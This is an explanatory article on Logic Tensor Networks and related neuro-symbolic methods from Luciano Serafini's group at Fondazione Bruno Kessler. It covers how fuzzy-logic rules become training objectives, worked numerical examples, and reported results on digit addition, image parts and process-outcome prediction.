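# Logic Tensor Networks and neuro-symbolic AI at Fondazione Bruno Kessler

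## What is the Trento group trying to combine, and why?

Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) are a method for training neural networks to respect logical rules. They belong to neuro-symbolic AI, a family of methods that combine neural networks, which learn from data, with explicit symbols and rules. Luciano Serafini of Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a private non-profit research foundation in Trento, Italy, introduced LTN in 2016 with Artur d'Avila Garcez of City, University of London.

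Serafini heads FBK's Data and Knowledge Management unit (DKM). FBK's *Augmented Intelligence* lists DKM among the nine research units of the center of that name. FBK says the unit aims to extract knowledge from data and experts and encode it for computers. Data and experts supply very different things, and most of the group's work on neural networks is about using both at once.

### From logics of context to machine learning

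Serafini started on the experts' side. He wrote his thesis on logic for knowledge representation, the branch of AI that puts facts into a formal language so that a program can draw conclusions from them. He joined FBK's predecessor, ITC-irst, around 1990. (FBK's short biography *Luciano Serafini* has 1990; a 2022 notice from FBK has October 1988.)

His first main contribution, according to FBK's profile *Luciano Serafini*, was to multi-context systems, which he worked on with Fausto Giunchiglia. Such a system divides knowledge into several smaller stores, each valid in its own context, and has rules for carrying conclusions from one to another. Between 2000 and 2010 he worked on semantic matching, the task of finding which categories correspond in different classifications. This is needed, for example, to merge the catalogs of two shops that sort the same goods into different category trees.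 Serafini proposed treating matching as a satisfiability problem, which means checking whether any assignment of "true" and "false" makes a given formula true. If no assignment makes "A and not B" true, everything in category A also belongs in category B.

Both lines of work start from knowledge that someone has already put into symbols. The logic can't be applied to a photograph or a sensor reading, which arrives as numbers. After 2010 Serafini turned to combining logic with machine learning, and he began LTN during a long visit to d'Avila Garcez's university in London.

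### What a network learns and what a rule adds

A small textbook problem shows the difference. Some people in a group smoke, and a program has to guess which.

A neural network receives each person as a list of numbers, such as age and location. It multiplies and adds these numbers using adjustable weights, layer after layer, and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1 for "this person smokes". The weights start out random, so the first scores are useless. Training repeatedly compares the scores with known answers, combines the errors into a single number (the loss), and changes each weight slightly to reduce it. The result is a function from ages and locations to scores, but nobody can read a general statement off it. Because this network handles each person separately, it also doesn't use the fact that all of someone's friends smoke.

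Daniele and Serafini (2020), in *Neural Networks Enhancement with Logical Knowledge*, write the missing piece as a rule in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects, their properties and their relations:

∀x ∀y (Smoker(x) ∧ Friends(x, y) → Smoker(y))

The formula means that for every x and every y, if x smokes and x is a friend of y, then y smokes. Smoker and Friends are predicates, symbols for a property and a relation. The variables x and y can stand for anyone, so the formula covers all 196 ordered pairs in a group of fourteen people and still applies if a fifteenth person joins.

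Classical logic can state that every friend of a smoker smokes, but not that smokers' friends *tend* to smoke. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, 2016) gives an example with fourteen imaginary people, including a smoker, a, whose friend b does not smoke. In classical logic, these facts and the "every" rule together imply both "b smokes" and "b does not smoke".

Fuzzy logic avoids the collapse by giving each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The rule is equivalent to "x does not smoke, or x is not a friend of y, or y smokes". Suppose the network's score for smoking is 0.9 for a and 0.3 for b, and the friendship is certain. "Not" subtracts a degree from 1, so the three parts have degrees 0.1, 0 and 0.3. Fuzzy logics differ in how they compute "or". Gödel logic takes the largest value, which makes the rule true to degree 0.3 for this pair, while Łukasiewicz logic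 adds the values up to a maximum of 1 and gets 0.4. If b's score rises to 0.8, the rule's degree rises to 0.8 in Gödel logic and 0.9 in Łukasiewicz logic. The combination is possible because the rule's degree changes gradually with the network's scores, so training can push it upward.

After training in the 2016 experiment, the rule about smokers' friends held to a degree above 0.9. A second rule, that smoking causes cancer, reached only 0.77 because two of the smokers in the data did not have cancer. These degrees depend on the chosen version of fuzzy logic as well as on the data, and are neither probabilities nor shares of cases.

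### The case for combining them

*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020; published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2022) is the full account of the method. It gives three reasons for looking beyond purely neural learning. Networks need a great many examples, they struggle with inputs unlike their training data, and people cannot easily understand what they have learned. Symbolic AI had done well at proving theorems and verifying systems, but it coped badly with incomplete knowledge and large amounts of inaccurate data, and its algorithms were often too slow for practical use. Daniele and Serafini illustrate the first reason by contrasting networks with a child who hears that a unicorn is a horse with a horn on its forehead and can then recognize one in a film without having seen an example.

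The argument is appealing, but it doesn't establish that a hybrid would have the strengths of both methods. A hybrid could instead have the weaknesses of both, requiring an expert to write rules while remaining opaque.

The broad claim that neural networks are poor at abstract reasoning no longer holds. By late 2026, general-purpose models, which are very large networks built without a hand-written knowledge base, solve hard mathematical problems, including some that had been open for decades. Developers often run the models' proofs through a proof checker, a symbolic program that verifies each step by fixed rules. But the checker examines a finished proof, and no one has to build its rules into the network. Its usefulness is a good reason to keep symbolic tools, but only weak support for training networks the way LTN does. The case for the Trento methods is stronger when the network is small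 and specialized, labeled examples are few, and an expert already knows a relevant rule. Serafini still makes the case in general terms. In his 2026 talk abstract, FBK's *Neuro-Symbolic AI and Logic Tensor Networks*, he describes neuro-symbolic AI as joining the learning abilities of networks to the reasoning power of logic.

### Where the group puts the rules

LTN's training objective is a score for how well the network's outputs satisfy a set of facts and rules written in Real Logic, a fuzzy first-order language. Training adjusts the weights to raise that score. After training, the standard method does not force the network to obey the rules when it classifies a new case.

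**In a correcting layer.** Knowledge Enhanced Neural Networks (KENN) keep the rules in the model at prediction time too. Daniele and Serafini (2022), in *Knowledge Enhanced Neural Networks for relational domains*, place an extra layer on top of an ordinary network. For each statement, such as "b smokes", the network first computes a raw score z, which can be any number, and a function σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The extra layer steps in just before the squeezing:

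final score = σ(z + Σ w · δ)

The sum runs over all the rules that mention the statement. For each rule, δ is a correction that would make the rule truer, and w is the rule's weight.

The smokers' rule shows where δ comes from. In Gödel logic an "or" is as true as its truest part, so the smallest effective change is to raise only that part. With the earlier degrees (0.1, 0 and 0.3), the truest part is "b smokes", and the layer raises b's score. If the network had given "a smokes" a middling degree and "b smokes" a degree near 0, the truest part would have been "a does not smoke", and the layer would have lowered a's score instead. KENN uses a smoothed version of this choice so that the network can be trained through it. Someone with many friends appears in many pairs, and the layer adds up the corrections from all of them.

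Training sets the rule weights along with the model's other parameters. If the data contradict a rule, its weight can fall to zero so that the rule has no effect, which is useful when the expert may be wrong. The layer applies each rule separately, so rules can conflict. For example, "A implies B" may push B up while "B implies C" pushes it down. Daniele and Serafini therefore stack several copies of the layer so that later copies can satisfy rules that the first did not.

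They tested KENN on Citeseer, a collection of 3,312 documents with 4,732 citations between them, where the task is to assign each document to one of six topics. The six rules express a single idea, that documents cite others on their own topic. In the harder version of the test, where no citations link the training documents to the test documents, the network with rules did about as well with a quarter of the documents for training as the plain network did with half. The gain in accuracy shrank from 5.2 percentage points with 10% of the documents to 0.1 points with 90%, and the latter could easily be chance. The promise of data efficiency therefore holds in this test, where the rule is sensible, as long as training data are scarce.

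The same test also gives evidence about where to put the rules. Semantic Based Regularization, another group's method, builds rules into the training objective much as LTN does. In the harder version of the test, where no citations connected training and test documents, it gained only 0.5 points with 10% of the documents. When citations did connect them, it gained 6.3 points to KENN's 11.0, and with 90% of the documents it beat KENN, 5.4 to 4.3. Daniele and Serafini attribute its small gain in the harder version to not having the rules at prediction time. They did not run LTN on Citeseer.

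LTN and KENN both need someone to supply the rules. *Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) lets the user leave parts of a rule open for training to fill in. It adds a "choice operator", written with square brackets, to propositional logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". The formula [a, b] ∧ [c, d] ∧ ¬e stands for four candidate rules, one for each way of picking a or b and then c or d. An expert who half trusts a rule r can write [r, true], and training will either keep r or replace it with "true", which effectively deletes it. The share of the knowledge that comes from the data rather than the expert ranges from none, with no brackets, to all, with brackets everywhere.

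Bizzaro and Daniele make the choice trainable by giving each option a weight between 0 and 1. They read [a, b] as "(first weight and a) or (second weight and b)", and their calculation always leaves exactly one weight above 0.5. They add random noise during training because training with Gödel logic otherwise tends to get stuck on a poor choice. At the end, the user keeps only the option whose weight is above 0.5.

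In most fuzzy logics this last step can change the model's answers. Suppose a has weight 0.6 and is true to degree 0.7, while b has weight 0.4 and is true to degree 0. Product logic multiplies for "and", so it gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which rounds to false. But the extracted rule is "a", and 0.7 rounds to true. Gödel logic takes the smaller value for "and", so it gets 0.6, which also rounds to true. Gödel logic agrees with the extracted rule for every formula and every input, except at values of exactly 0.5, so the rule a person reads gives the same yes-or-no answers as the logical part of the trained model.

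One of their tests used tic-tac-toe boards made of handwritten digits, with 0 for X, 1 for O and 2 for a blank. The training labels showed only whether X had won, so the model had to learn to tell the digits apart and discover the winning condition at the same time. In 4 of 30 runs it found the exact rule, a list of the eight winning lines. Bizzaro and Daniele then had to inspect the network's outputs to find which one stood for X. The method's rules are readable, but it scored lower than a standard neural network on ordinary tables of data. Across 12 datasets it averaged 0.85 on F1, a measure that balances false alarms against misses, while the neural network averaged 0.89. The rule language also has no "for every", so the rule about smokers' friends would need a separate copy for each pair of people.

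### LTN from 2016 to 2026

The 2016 paper tested LTN on the small smokers experiment. Researchers later applied it to recognizing relations between objects in images, reasoning over formal classifications of concepts, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from reward. In 2020 Samy Badreddine and Michael Spranger of Sony joined the two original authors for the full account, which came with a new version of the software and appeared in the journal two years later. Extensions have continued into 2026. In August, *sLTN* (2026) added rules about positions in structured data, and in November, *Temporal Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) added reasoning about points and intervals of time.

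The journal *Artificial Intelligence* (AIJ) gave the 2022 article its 2026 Prominent Paper Award for "pioneering a robust framework for Neuro-Symbolic AI". IJCAI lists a keynote by Serafini on 18 August 2026 at IJCAI-ECAI in Bremen, a leading international AI conference (*Neuro-Symbolic AI and Logic Tensor Networks*, 2026). FBK announced that Bizzaro, a doctoral student in DKM, and Daniele, a former member, won the Marco Cadoli Best Student Paper Award at KR 2026, a conference on knowledge representation. These honors are a fair sign of the group's standing among its peers, but experiments are needed to establish whether a network learns better with LTN than without it.

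## How do Logic Tensor Networks turn logical rules into a training objective?

LTN computes its training score in steps, from single symbols to the whole knowledge base. Training then works backward through the same steps to measure how each weight affects the score.

### Grounding the symbols

Real Logic has the usual vocabulary of first-order logic. Besides predicates and variables there are constants, which name particular objects, and functions such as "age of x", which lead from an object to a number or to another object. In ordinary logic nothing ties these symbols to data. Real Logic supplies the tie with a grounding, which gives each symbol a numerical meaning. (Logicians usually use "grounding" for something else, the replacement of variables by constants.)

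A constant becomes a tensor, an array of numbers such as a row of measurements or the pixels of an image. Function symbols become numerical functions, and predicates become functions with outputs between 0 and 1, usually neural networks. A variable becomes a finite list of tensors, typically a batch of training examples, so "for all x" means "for all the examples in this batch". A rule that holds for every example in the batch may fail for the next one, so the logic is no longer sound when a sample replaces the whole domain, as van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) point out in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*.

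The user can fix a grounding in advance, as with an image's pixels, or leave it to training, as with the weights of a predicate's network. Training can also learn the groundings of objects. Badreddine and colleagues do this in their version of the smokers problem, where they have no ages or locations for the fourteen people, only some facts about who smokes, who is friends with whom and who has cancer. They represent each person by five initially random numbers, which training adjusts along with three small networks for Smokes, Friends and Cancer.

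### Connectives and quantifiers

The smallest formulas apply one predicate to its objects. With fourteen people, Smokes(x) gives a list of 14 degrees of truth and Friends(x, y) gives a table of 14 by 14. The connectives then combine such lists and tables entry by entry. Badreddine and colleagues use the operators of product logic:

- not a = 1 − a
- a and b = ab
- a or b = a + b − ab
- a implies b = 1 − a + ab

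The formula for "implies" comes from rewriting "a implies b" as "not a, or b". When a and b are exactly 0 or 1, all four formulas agree with classical logic, but in between, some classical laws fail. For example, the rule "if x smokes, then x smokes" is always true in classical logic, but if the network's score for smoking is 0.6, the rule's truth value is only 0.76. Training on this rule would push the smoking score toward 1, although the rule carries no information about who smokes.

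A quantifier reduces a list of degrees a₁, …, aₙ to one number by means of a generalized mean:

- there exists = ((a₁ᵖ + … + aₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)
- for all = 1 − (((1 − a₁)ᵖ + … + (1 − aₙ)ᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The "for all" formula averages the errors (distances from full truth) and subtracts the result from 1. The exponent p, which is at least 1, sets how strict the quantifiers are. At p = 1, both are plain averages. As p grows, "there exists" approaches the largest degree in the list and "for all" approaches the smallest, which are their values in classical logic.

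At low p, the formulas only loosely match the classical quantifiers. Suppose one of ten candidates has a property to degree 1 and the others have it to degree 0. "There exists" is true in classical logic, but the formula gives 0.10 at p = 1, 0.32 at p = 2 and 0.68 at p = 6. Starting with a high p is also a problem, because the network's first scores are random and a strict "there exists" concentrates training on whichever candidate happens to score highest. For the rule that everyone has a friend, Badreddine and colleagues therefore begin with p = 1 and switch to p = 6 after 200 passes over the data.

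Most "for all" rules use p = 2, but the rules that friendship is mutual and that nobody is their own friend use p = 6, because those two should have no exceptions. So whoever writes a rule for LTN also has to decide how far to tolerate exceptions, and the rule's text doesn't show that decision.

Two variants of the quantifiers reduce computation. A guarded quantifier averages over only the cases that meet a yes-or-no condition, such as people under ten. A diagonal quantifier goes through matched pairs, such as each image with its own label, instead of every combination of image and label.

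### A worked example

One example is the rule that all smokers have cancer, ∀x (Smokes(x) → Cancer(x)). The table below shows the scores the networks currently give three people, where a is the score for "smokes" and b is the score for "cancer". The last two columns are derivatives, which show how fast the rule's degree of truth for each person, 1 − a + ab, changes as a score rises. The derivative is b − 1 for "smokes" and a for "cancer".

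| Person | Smokes (a) | Cancer (b) | Rule's degree | Effect of raising "cancer" | Effect of raising "smokes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.82 | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| Bruno | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.82 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| Carla | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.44 | +0.8 | −0.7 |

The truth degree of "for all" is 0.69 at p = 1, 0.64 at p = 2 and 0.53 at p = 6, approaching Carla's 0.44 as p increases. The exponent also changes how much each person's case influences training. At p = 1, a small improvement in any of the three degrees counts equally. At p = 2, an improvement in Carla's counts about three times as much as the same improvement in Anna's or Bruno's, and at p = 6 about 290 times as much.

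Training can raise the rule's degree for Carla in two ways. Raising her "cancer" score by 0.1 increases the degree from 0.44 to 0.52, and lowering her "smokes" score by 0.1 increases it to 0.51. The first change is a numerical version of modus ponens (she smokes, so she has cancer), and the second is a numerical version of modus tollens (she doesn't have cancer, so she doesn't smoke). Gradient training does both at once, in proportion to the derivatives, so here it raises "cancer" slightly more than it lowers "smokes".

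The rule doesn't determine which repair is right. Training favors one because of the networks' current scores, and with a "smokes" score of 0.6 it would favor the other. The rule would also be completely true if the network gave everyone a "smokes" score of 0. That would be a simple reasoning shortcut, in which a network satisfies the rules but gives a concept the wrong meaning. Recorded facts are the main protection against this. If the knowledge base contains the fact that Carla smokes, lowering her "smokes" score makes that fact less true.

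### One number for the whole knowledge base

A final generalized mean, usually the "for all" formula with p = 2, combines the degrees of truth of all the facts and rules into the satisfaction of the knowledge base. For example, if the rule about smokers has a degree of truth of 0.64 and a second formula, which collects the recorded facts, has 0.90, their joint satisfaction is 0.74. Training adjusts the weights to make this number as large as possible, which the software does by minimizing a loss equal to 1 minus the satisfaction, here 0.26.

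LTN needs no extra mechanism to learn from ordinary labeled examples, because the labels can be written as logical formulas. In *LTNtorch*, Carraro, Serafini and Aiolli (2024) train an image classifier with two formulas, which state that every picture labeled as a dog is a dog and that every picture labeled as a cat is not a dog. LTNtorch is a version of LTN for PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks. Each training step assigns a new batch of pictures to the formulas' two variables, computes the formulas and the loss, and passes the gradient (the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights) back through the logical operators into the network. The training loop takes about twenty lines of code.

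A classifier can be fully accurate without fully satisfying a rule. If it gives every dog a score of 0.7 and the cut-off is 0.5, it classifies all the dogs correctly, but "every picture in the dog pile is a dog" is true only to degree 0.7. Training can therefore keep raising the scores after the classifier has stopped making mistakes.

Because facts and rules enter the same average, LTN can fit one less closely to fit the other better. In the smokers problem of Badreddine and colleagues, training slightly altered the scores for the two smokers without cancer, whose recorded facts contradict the rule that smokers get cancer. It also left the rule that smokers' friends smoke partly unsatisfied, because too many facts contradicted it. This compromise is reasonable if the rules are as trustworthy as the data, but if an expert has written a bad rule, training moves correct scores away from the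 facts. Unlike KENN, standard LTN has no learned rule weights that could switch such a rule off, although Badreddine and colleagues describe a way to add them.

After training, the user can query the truth of any formula in the language, including formulas that aren't in the knowledge base. LTN returns the formula's degree of truth under the trained grounding, computed exactly as it computes the rules' degrees of truth during training. In the smokers problem, the degree of truth of "everyone with cancer smokes" rose during training, while that of "anyone with cancer is a friend of everyone" fell. If the formula has a free variable, as in Smokes(x), LTN returns a list with one degree per person. The user can also ask about people who were not in the training data.

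Query answers also depend on p. Badreddine and colleagues use p = 5 for queries so that exceptions count more than they do during training. With the scores for Anna, Bruno and Carla, the rule about smokers would get 0.64 with the training setting and 0.55 with the query setting. A truth query also describes only the network that one training run produced. Checking whether a formula follows from the knowledge base is harder and requires a search for counterexamples.

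### Which operators can a network learn from?

Logicians have studied dozens of formulas for "and", "or" and "implies" that agree with classical logic at 0 and 1. For training, the formulas' derivatives matter just as much. In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020), van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen examined a large collection of these formulas mathematically and in experiments, and found that many, including some of the best known, were highly unsuitable for learning.

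One common fault is a vanishing gradient, where the derivatives are zero or too small for training to make progress. Łukasiewicz logic computes "for all" by adding up the n degrees, subtracting n − 1 and replacing any negative result with 0. If 100 people each satisfy a rule to degree 0.98, the sum is 98 and the result is 0. A small improvement for any of them still leaves the result at 0, so the gradient is zero even though the rule almost holds. Multiplying the degrees works better, but not when there are many of them. With 1,000 people at 0.98, the product and its derivatives are each about two billionths.

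Gödel logic has a different fault. It picks out a single value, so only one input has a nonzero derivative. With a "for all" of this kind, each training step would correct only one person.

An example from van Krieken and colleagues shows why the product operators do better. Given a picture of two objects, a network assigns 0.9 to "the first is a chair" and 0.95 to "the second is part of the first". For the second object, it assigns 0.5 to "cushion" and 0.1 to "armrest". The background rule is that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. They suggest that a sensible supervisor would raise the score for "cushion", the more likely of the two. With the product operators, the rule's degree of truth is 0.62, and the derivatives are +0.77 for "cushion", +0.43 for "armrest", −0.43 for "chair" and −0.41 for "part of". Training therefore raises "cushion" the most, as the supervisor would,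 and also changes the other scores a little. The Gödel operators would change only "cushion".

The product version of "implies" still has a bias, as Bruno's row of the table shows. He probably neither smokes nor has cancer, and the rule's effect on him is almost entirely to push "smokes" further down. Van Krieken and colleagues discuss the problem with the rule "all ravens are black". When a network classifies an object as a raven that isn't black, the object may really be a black raven, or it may be something else that isn't black. The second explanation is usually more likely, because the world contains far more non-black things that aren't ravens than it contains ravens. But the same imbalance means that most of the training signal from the rule comes from things that aren't ravens. The researchers designed a new family of "sigmoidal" implications to address this, and these did better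 than the other implications they tried in an experiment with a mixture of labeled and unlabeled data.

Badreddine and colleagues adopted the product operators in response to this analysis and then fixed their remaining problems. If a and b are both 0, the derivatives of ab are also 0, so training can't raise the truth value of an "and" whose two parts are completely false. The generalized means cause problems when a "for all" is almost perfectly true, because their derivatives contain a factor that grows without limit as the errors approach zero. Badreddine and colleagues call this an exploding gradient and report encountering it in practice. A second factor shrinks at the same time, so the derivative stays moderate in exact arithmetic, but software computes the factors separately and has to multiply infinity by zero when every error is exactly zero.

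The "stable" operators avoid this problem by moving each degree slightly away from the end of the scale that causes it. Before applying "and" or "there exists", they replace each degree a by (1 − ε)a + ε, where ε is a tiny positive number, so that no input is exactly 0. Before "or" and "for all", they replace a by (1 − ε)a, so that no input is exactly 1. For "implies", they move the if-part away from 0 and the then-part away from 1. Fuzzy logic proper requires "a and true" to equal a, but with the stable operators the result is very slightly different.

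A larger conflict between logic and learning remains. Van Krieken and colleagues got their biggest improvement over a network without rules by mixing operators from different fuzzy logics, but the mixtures no longer obey the usual logical laws. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) reaches the same conclusion. It finds that the derivatives of LTN's "implies" match classical rules of inference, but that the most effective "for all" adds up the logarithms of the degrees of truth, unlike LTN's. Among the sets of connectives that still form a coherent logic, LTN's product connectives perform best. A user who cares only about accuracy might do better with a mixture, but would then have less reason to interpret the resulting values as degrees of truth.

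### Time, order and conflicting rules

In the 2022 version of LTN, a variable ranges over a flat collection of objects. A video, for example, is one object, and the language cannot refer directly to its frames or their order. In *sLTN*, Serafini and Davide Rinaldi of Nokia Bell Labs add time steps, sequence positions and graph nodes to the language.

Their running example uses short videos in which a handwritten digit gradually appears. One of the rules is that a digit that is complete in one frame is also complete in the next:

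∀t, t′ | next(t, t′) : (Complete(xₜ) → Complete(xₜ′))

The part after the vertical bar is a guard. For a video of eight frames, "next" is an 8-by-8 table with a 1 for each of the seven pairs of consecutive frames and a 0 everywhere else. The quantifier averages only over the pairs marked 1. The table can also hold values between 0 and 1, so that a pair counts partially. The user can set separate exponents for "at all times" and "for all videos", for example to be strict about time while tolerating a few odd videos.

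The other main addition deals with rules that pull the weights in different directions. Standard LTN merges all the formulas into one satisfaction score before computing any derivatives, so the average can be good even when training has satisfied some rules at the expense of another. *sLTN* can instead compute a separate gradient for each rule and then combine them. Rinaldi and Serafini use an existing method for this, PCGrad, which removes from each gradient the part that conflicts with another.

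Suppose a network has two weights. The best direction for rule A is to raise the first weight by 1, written (1, 0), and the best direction for rule B is (−1, 1). Adding them gives (0, 1), which helps B and does nothing for A. PCGrad trims the two directions to (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) before adding them, which gives (0.5, 1.5). This step improves A and helps B as much as the plain sum did. If the two directions are exactly opposite, though, trimming leaves nothing of either, so the method can't reconcile rules that flatly contradict each other.

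Moving a knowledge base from LTNtorch to *sLTN* can change its truth values, so it's worth checking the operators. By default, *sLTN* computes "a implies b" as b/a when a is larger than b, and as 1 otherwise. For Anna, Bruno and Carla this gives 0.89, 0.50 and 0.38, and the value of "for all" at p = 2 falls from 0.64 to 0.53, although the networks' scores haven't changed. Rinaldi and Serafini present the video task mainly as a tutorial and write that the library still needs "further stabilization, testing, and systematic empirical validation".

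## How well do Logic Tensor Networks learn and reason?

LTN can learn a concept that is not directly recorded in the data, as long as a rule connects it to something that is. The standard test of this ability is adding handwritten digits.

### Learning digits from their sums

Badreddine and colleagues trained a network on pairs of images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, labelling each pair only with the sum of its digits. For example, a pair showing a 3 and an 8 had the label 11. The knowledge base contained one rule: for every pair of images x and y with sum n, there are digits d₁ and d₂ that add up to n, where x shows d₁ and y shows d₂.

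If the sum is 3, the digits can only be 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0, so training raises only the scores for those combinations. A single pair of images with this sum doesn't determine which combination is correct, but other pairs resolve the ambiguity. A sum of 0 means that both images show a 0, and once the network recognizes a 0, it can learn what a 1 looks like from pairs that sum to 1.

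The ordinary network in the comparison had no rule and sorted each pair directly into one of the 19 possible sums, or one of 199 for two-digit numbers. The third system, DeepProbLog, combines neural networks with probabilistic logic programs. The table gives the percentage of correct sums on new images.

| Training examples | Ordinary network | LTN | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 single-digit sums | 95.95 | 98.04 | 97.20 |
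| 3,000 single-digit sums | 70.59 | 93.49 | 92.18 |
| 15,000 two-digit sums | 47.19 | 95.37 | 95.16 |
| 1,500 two-digit sums | 2.07 | 88.21 | 87.21 |

The rule helps most when examples are scarce. With 1,500 two-digit examples, the ordinary network gets fewer than eight per possible sum on average and does little better than guessing. LTN scores lower on two-digit numbers (88.21%) than on single digits (93.49%) because it has to classify four images correctly instead of two. Both scores correspond to about 97% accuracy per image.

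Training got stuck at the start in about one run in five, so the averages for LTN and the ordinary network cover only the best 10 of 15 runs. The DeepProbLog figures come from that system's own paper. LTN's lead of about one point over DeepProbLog is therefore no evidence that LTN is better. Its lead over the ordinary network is far too large to dismiss for these reasons, but LTN was given a complete and correct rule for addition, which the ordinary network had to learn.

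Newer methods have improved on these results. In *NeSyCat Torch*, Schellhorn, Mossakowski and Gehrke (2026) report better speed and accuracy than LTN and DeepProbLog. Researchers now also test much longer numbers, which are a problem for a rule written like LTN's because the combinations to consider grow from 10,000 (four digits) for two-digit numbers to 100 million (eight digits) for four-digit numbers. In the experiments of *DPNL* (2026), DeepProbLog matched the new method's accuracy on two-digit numbers but did not finish on longer ones.

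One remedy is to add column by column, so that each step involves only two digits and the carry. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) includes tests with this encoding. *Π-NeSy* (2025) covers numbers of up to 100 digits and reports higher accuracy than other neuro-symbolic methods, including LTN, especially at 15 and 100 digits. *DeepProofLog* (2025) reports about the same accuracy as existing exact methods but much faster training.

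*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* also compares putting logic in the training objective, as LTN does, with building it into the model. Building it into the model gave the best accuracy on digit addition and did better at judging whether small Sudoku grids made of digit images were valid. KENN's advantage on Citeseer when no citations linked the training and test documents is consistent with these results.

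### Objects and their parts

Unlike the rules of addition, rules about photographs usually have exceptions. Most cats have tails, for example, but some don't. In *Logic Tensor Networks for Semantic Image Interpretation*, Donadello, Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2017) tested LTN on PASCAL-Part, a set of 10,103 images with labeled boxes around objects and their parts. After merging similar labels, they had 20 kinds of whole object and 39 kinds of part. They trained on 80% of the images and tested on the rest.

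An existing object detector, Fast R-CNN, scored each box for every label, and LTN received those scores and the box's coordinates instead of the pixels. Its task was to classify the contents of each box and identify which objects were parts of which others. Some rules listed the possible parts of each object, which are available from sources such as the lexical database WordNet. Others stated that two things can't be parts of each other, that whole objects aren't parts of anything, and that parts have no parts of their own.

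The researchers measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which has a maximum of 1 and is high when a method finds most of the true cases with few false alarms. In classifying indoor objects, LTN with rules scored 0.800 and Fast R-CNN scored 0.756. Fast R-CNN scored higher on animals, by 0.05, and on vehicles, by 0.037.

On the part-of relation, LTN scored 0.598 against 0.172 for the baseline. The baseline was a fixed formula based on how much of one box lay inside the other and whether the two labels were compatible. It was not trained on the labeled pairs, so much of the gap may be due to training rather than logic.

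Comparing an LTN trained on labels alone with one trained on labels and rules is a better test of the rules. For indoor objects, the version with rules did better on both tasks. Donadello and colleagues then put random errors into 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the training labels. Both versions got worse, but the one with rules declined less, and the gap grew with the number of errors. This makes sense, because a false label that makes a wheel part of a cat conflicts with the rules, while most correct labels agree with them.

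The version with rules also did well with half of the training data for indoor objects, scoring 0.767 on object types and 0.623 on part-of. The part-of score is slightly higher than with all the data, so differences of two or three hundredths may be chance. The gaps between LTN and Fast R-CNN are not much larger than that.

### Predicting how a process will end

De Santis, Park and Zanichelli (2026) report a much less favorable result for standard LTN in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks*. The task is to predict the outcome of a case, such as a hospital stay or a loan application, from its first few events. They used four real event logs: one on sepsis patients, two on loan applications (BPIC2012 and BPIC2017) and one on traffic fines.

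Their rules concern the order of events, their timing, and attributes of the case. In a hospital, for example, an examination must follow the review of a patient's history, and low oxygen saturation after surgery raises the risk of complications. Experts can write such rules, or software can extract them from past cases.

De Santis and colleagues trained two standard sequence networks, an LSTM and a Transformer, each in four ways. The table shows the LSTM's F1 scores (0 to 100) on later cases, averaged over five runs.

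| Event log | Ordinary training | LTN, labels only | LTN, labels and all rules | LTN, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 70.6 | 69.1 | 18.8 | 75.8 |
| BPIC2012 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 45.0 | 57.3 |
| BPIC2017 | 69.5 | 69.7 | 66.3 | 70.7 |
| Traffic fines | 66.9 | 67.3 | 46.4 | 68.2 |

Adding all the rules in the standard way lowered the LSTM's F1 score on every log, and the Transformer showed the same pattern. On the sepsis log, which had only two possible outcomes, the LSTM's accuracy fell to 21%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

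The researchers attribute this to the networks satisfying the rules trivially. An "if … then" rule is true whenever its then-part is true, so a network can satisfy "late antibiotics lead to complications" by predicting complications for everyone. The labels penalize such predictions, but they make up only two formulas in the knowledge base, one for each outcome, so their effect on overall satisfaction shrinks as rules are added.

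The two-stage method starts with five passes over the data in which the labels get 80% of the weight and the rules 20%. It then scores each rule on a separate set of cases:

rule's score = m · e^(−λv)

Here m is the rule's average degree of truth, v is the variance of that degree across cases, and λ is 1 or 2. With λ = 1, a rule with an average of 0.9 and a variance of 0.01 scores 0.89, while one with an average of 0.6 and a variance of 0.2 scores 0.49. The method drops rules that score below a threshold and trains on the rest for 50 more passes.

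This fixed the problem. The two-stage LSTM gained about 5 points over ordinary training on the sepsis log and on BPIC2012, and little more than 1 point on the other two logs. The Transformer's gains ranged from 0.4 points on traffic fines to 10.3 on BPIC2012. De Santis and colleagues did not test the weighting and the pruning separately, so it isn't clear which of them improved the results. The pruning score also measures only how well a rule agrees with what the network has learned so far. A rule whose condition is almost never met gets a nearly perfect score, while pruning could remove a legal requirement that people often ignored in the past.

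In a second test, the researchers added cases that obeyed the rules. Such cases made up only 4% of the sepsis training data but 32% of the test data. The two-stage LSTM scored 90.0 and the ordinary one 73.3. This is useful evidence for an organization that expects compliance to improve, but choosing test cases that obey the rules favors a network that has learned them.

### Adding a language model

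*sLTN* lists four works that combine LTN with large language models. One of them, *From Large Language Model Predicates to Logic Tensor Networks* (Haufe and Stolzenburg, 2026), describes a system built to tell valid offers from invoices, price lists and other purchasing documents at a German university. Because the documents contained personal data, the researchers ran a fairly small language model, with 14 billion parameters, on the university's own computers. The model graded each document on eight properties, such as whether it had an offer number, and a fuzzy-logic layer combined the grades into a decision.

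The system was tested on 200 documents, 35% of them valid offers, and the F1 scores were averaged over 25 splits into training and test data. The best combination of language model and logic reached 0.874. The same language model reached 0.843 without the logic layer, and a larger one with 32 billion parameters reached 0.884. An LTN that used no language model and learned the properties directly from the text did best, with 0.899.

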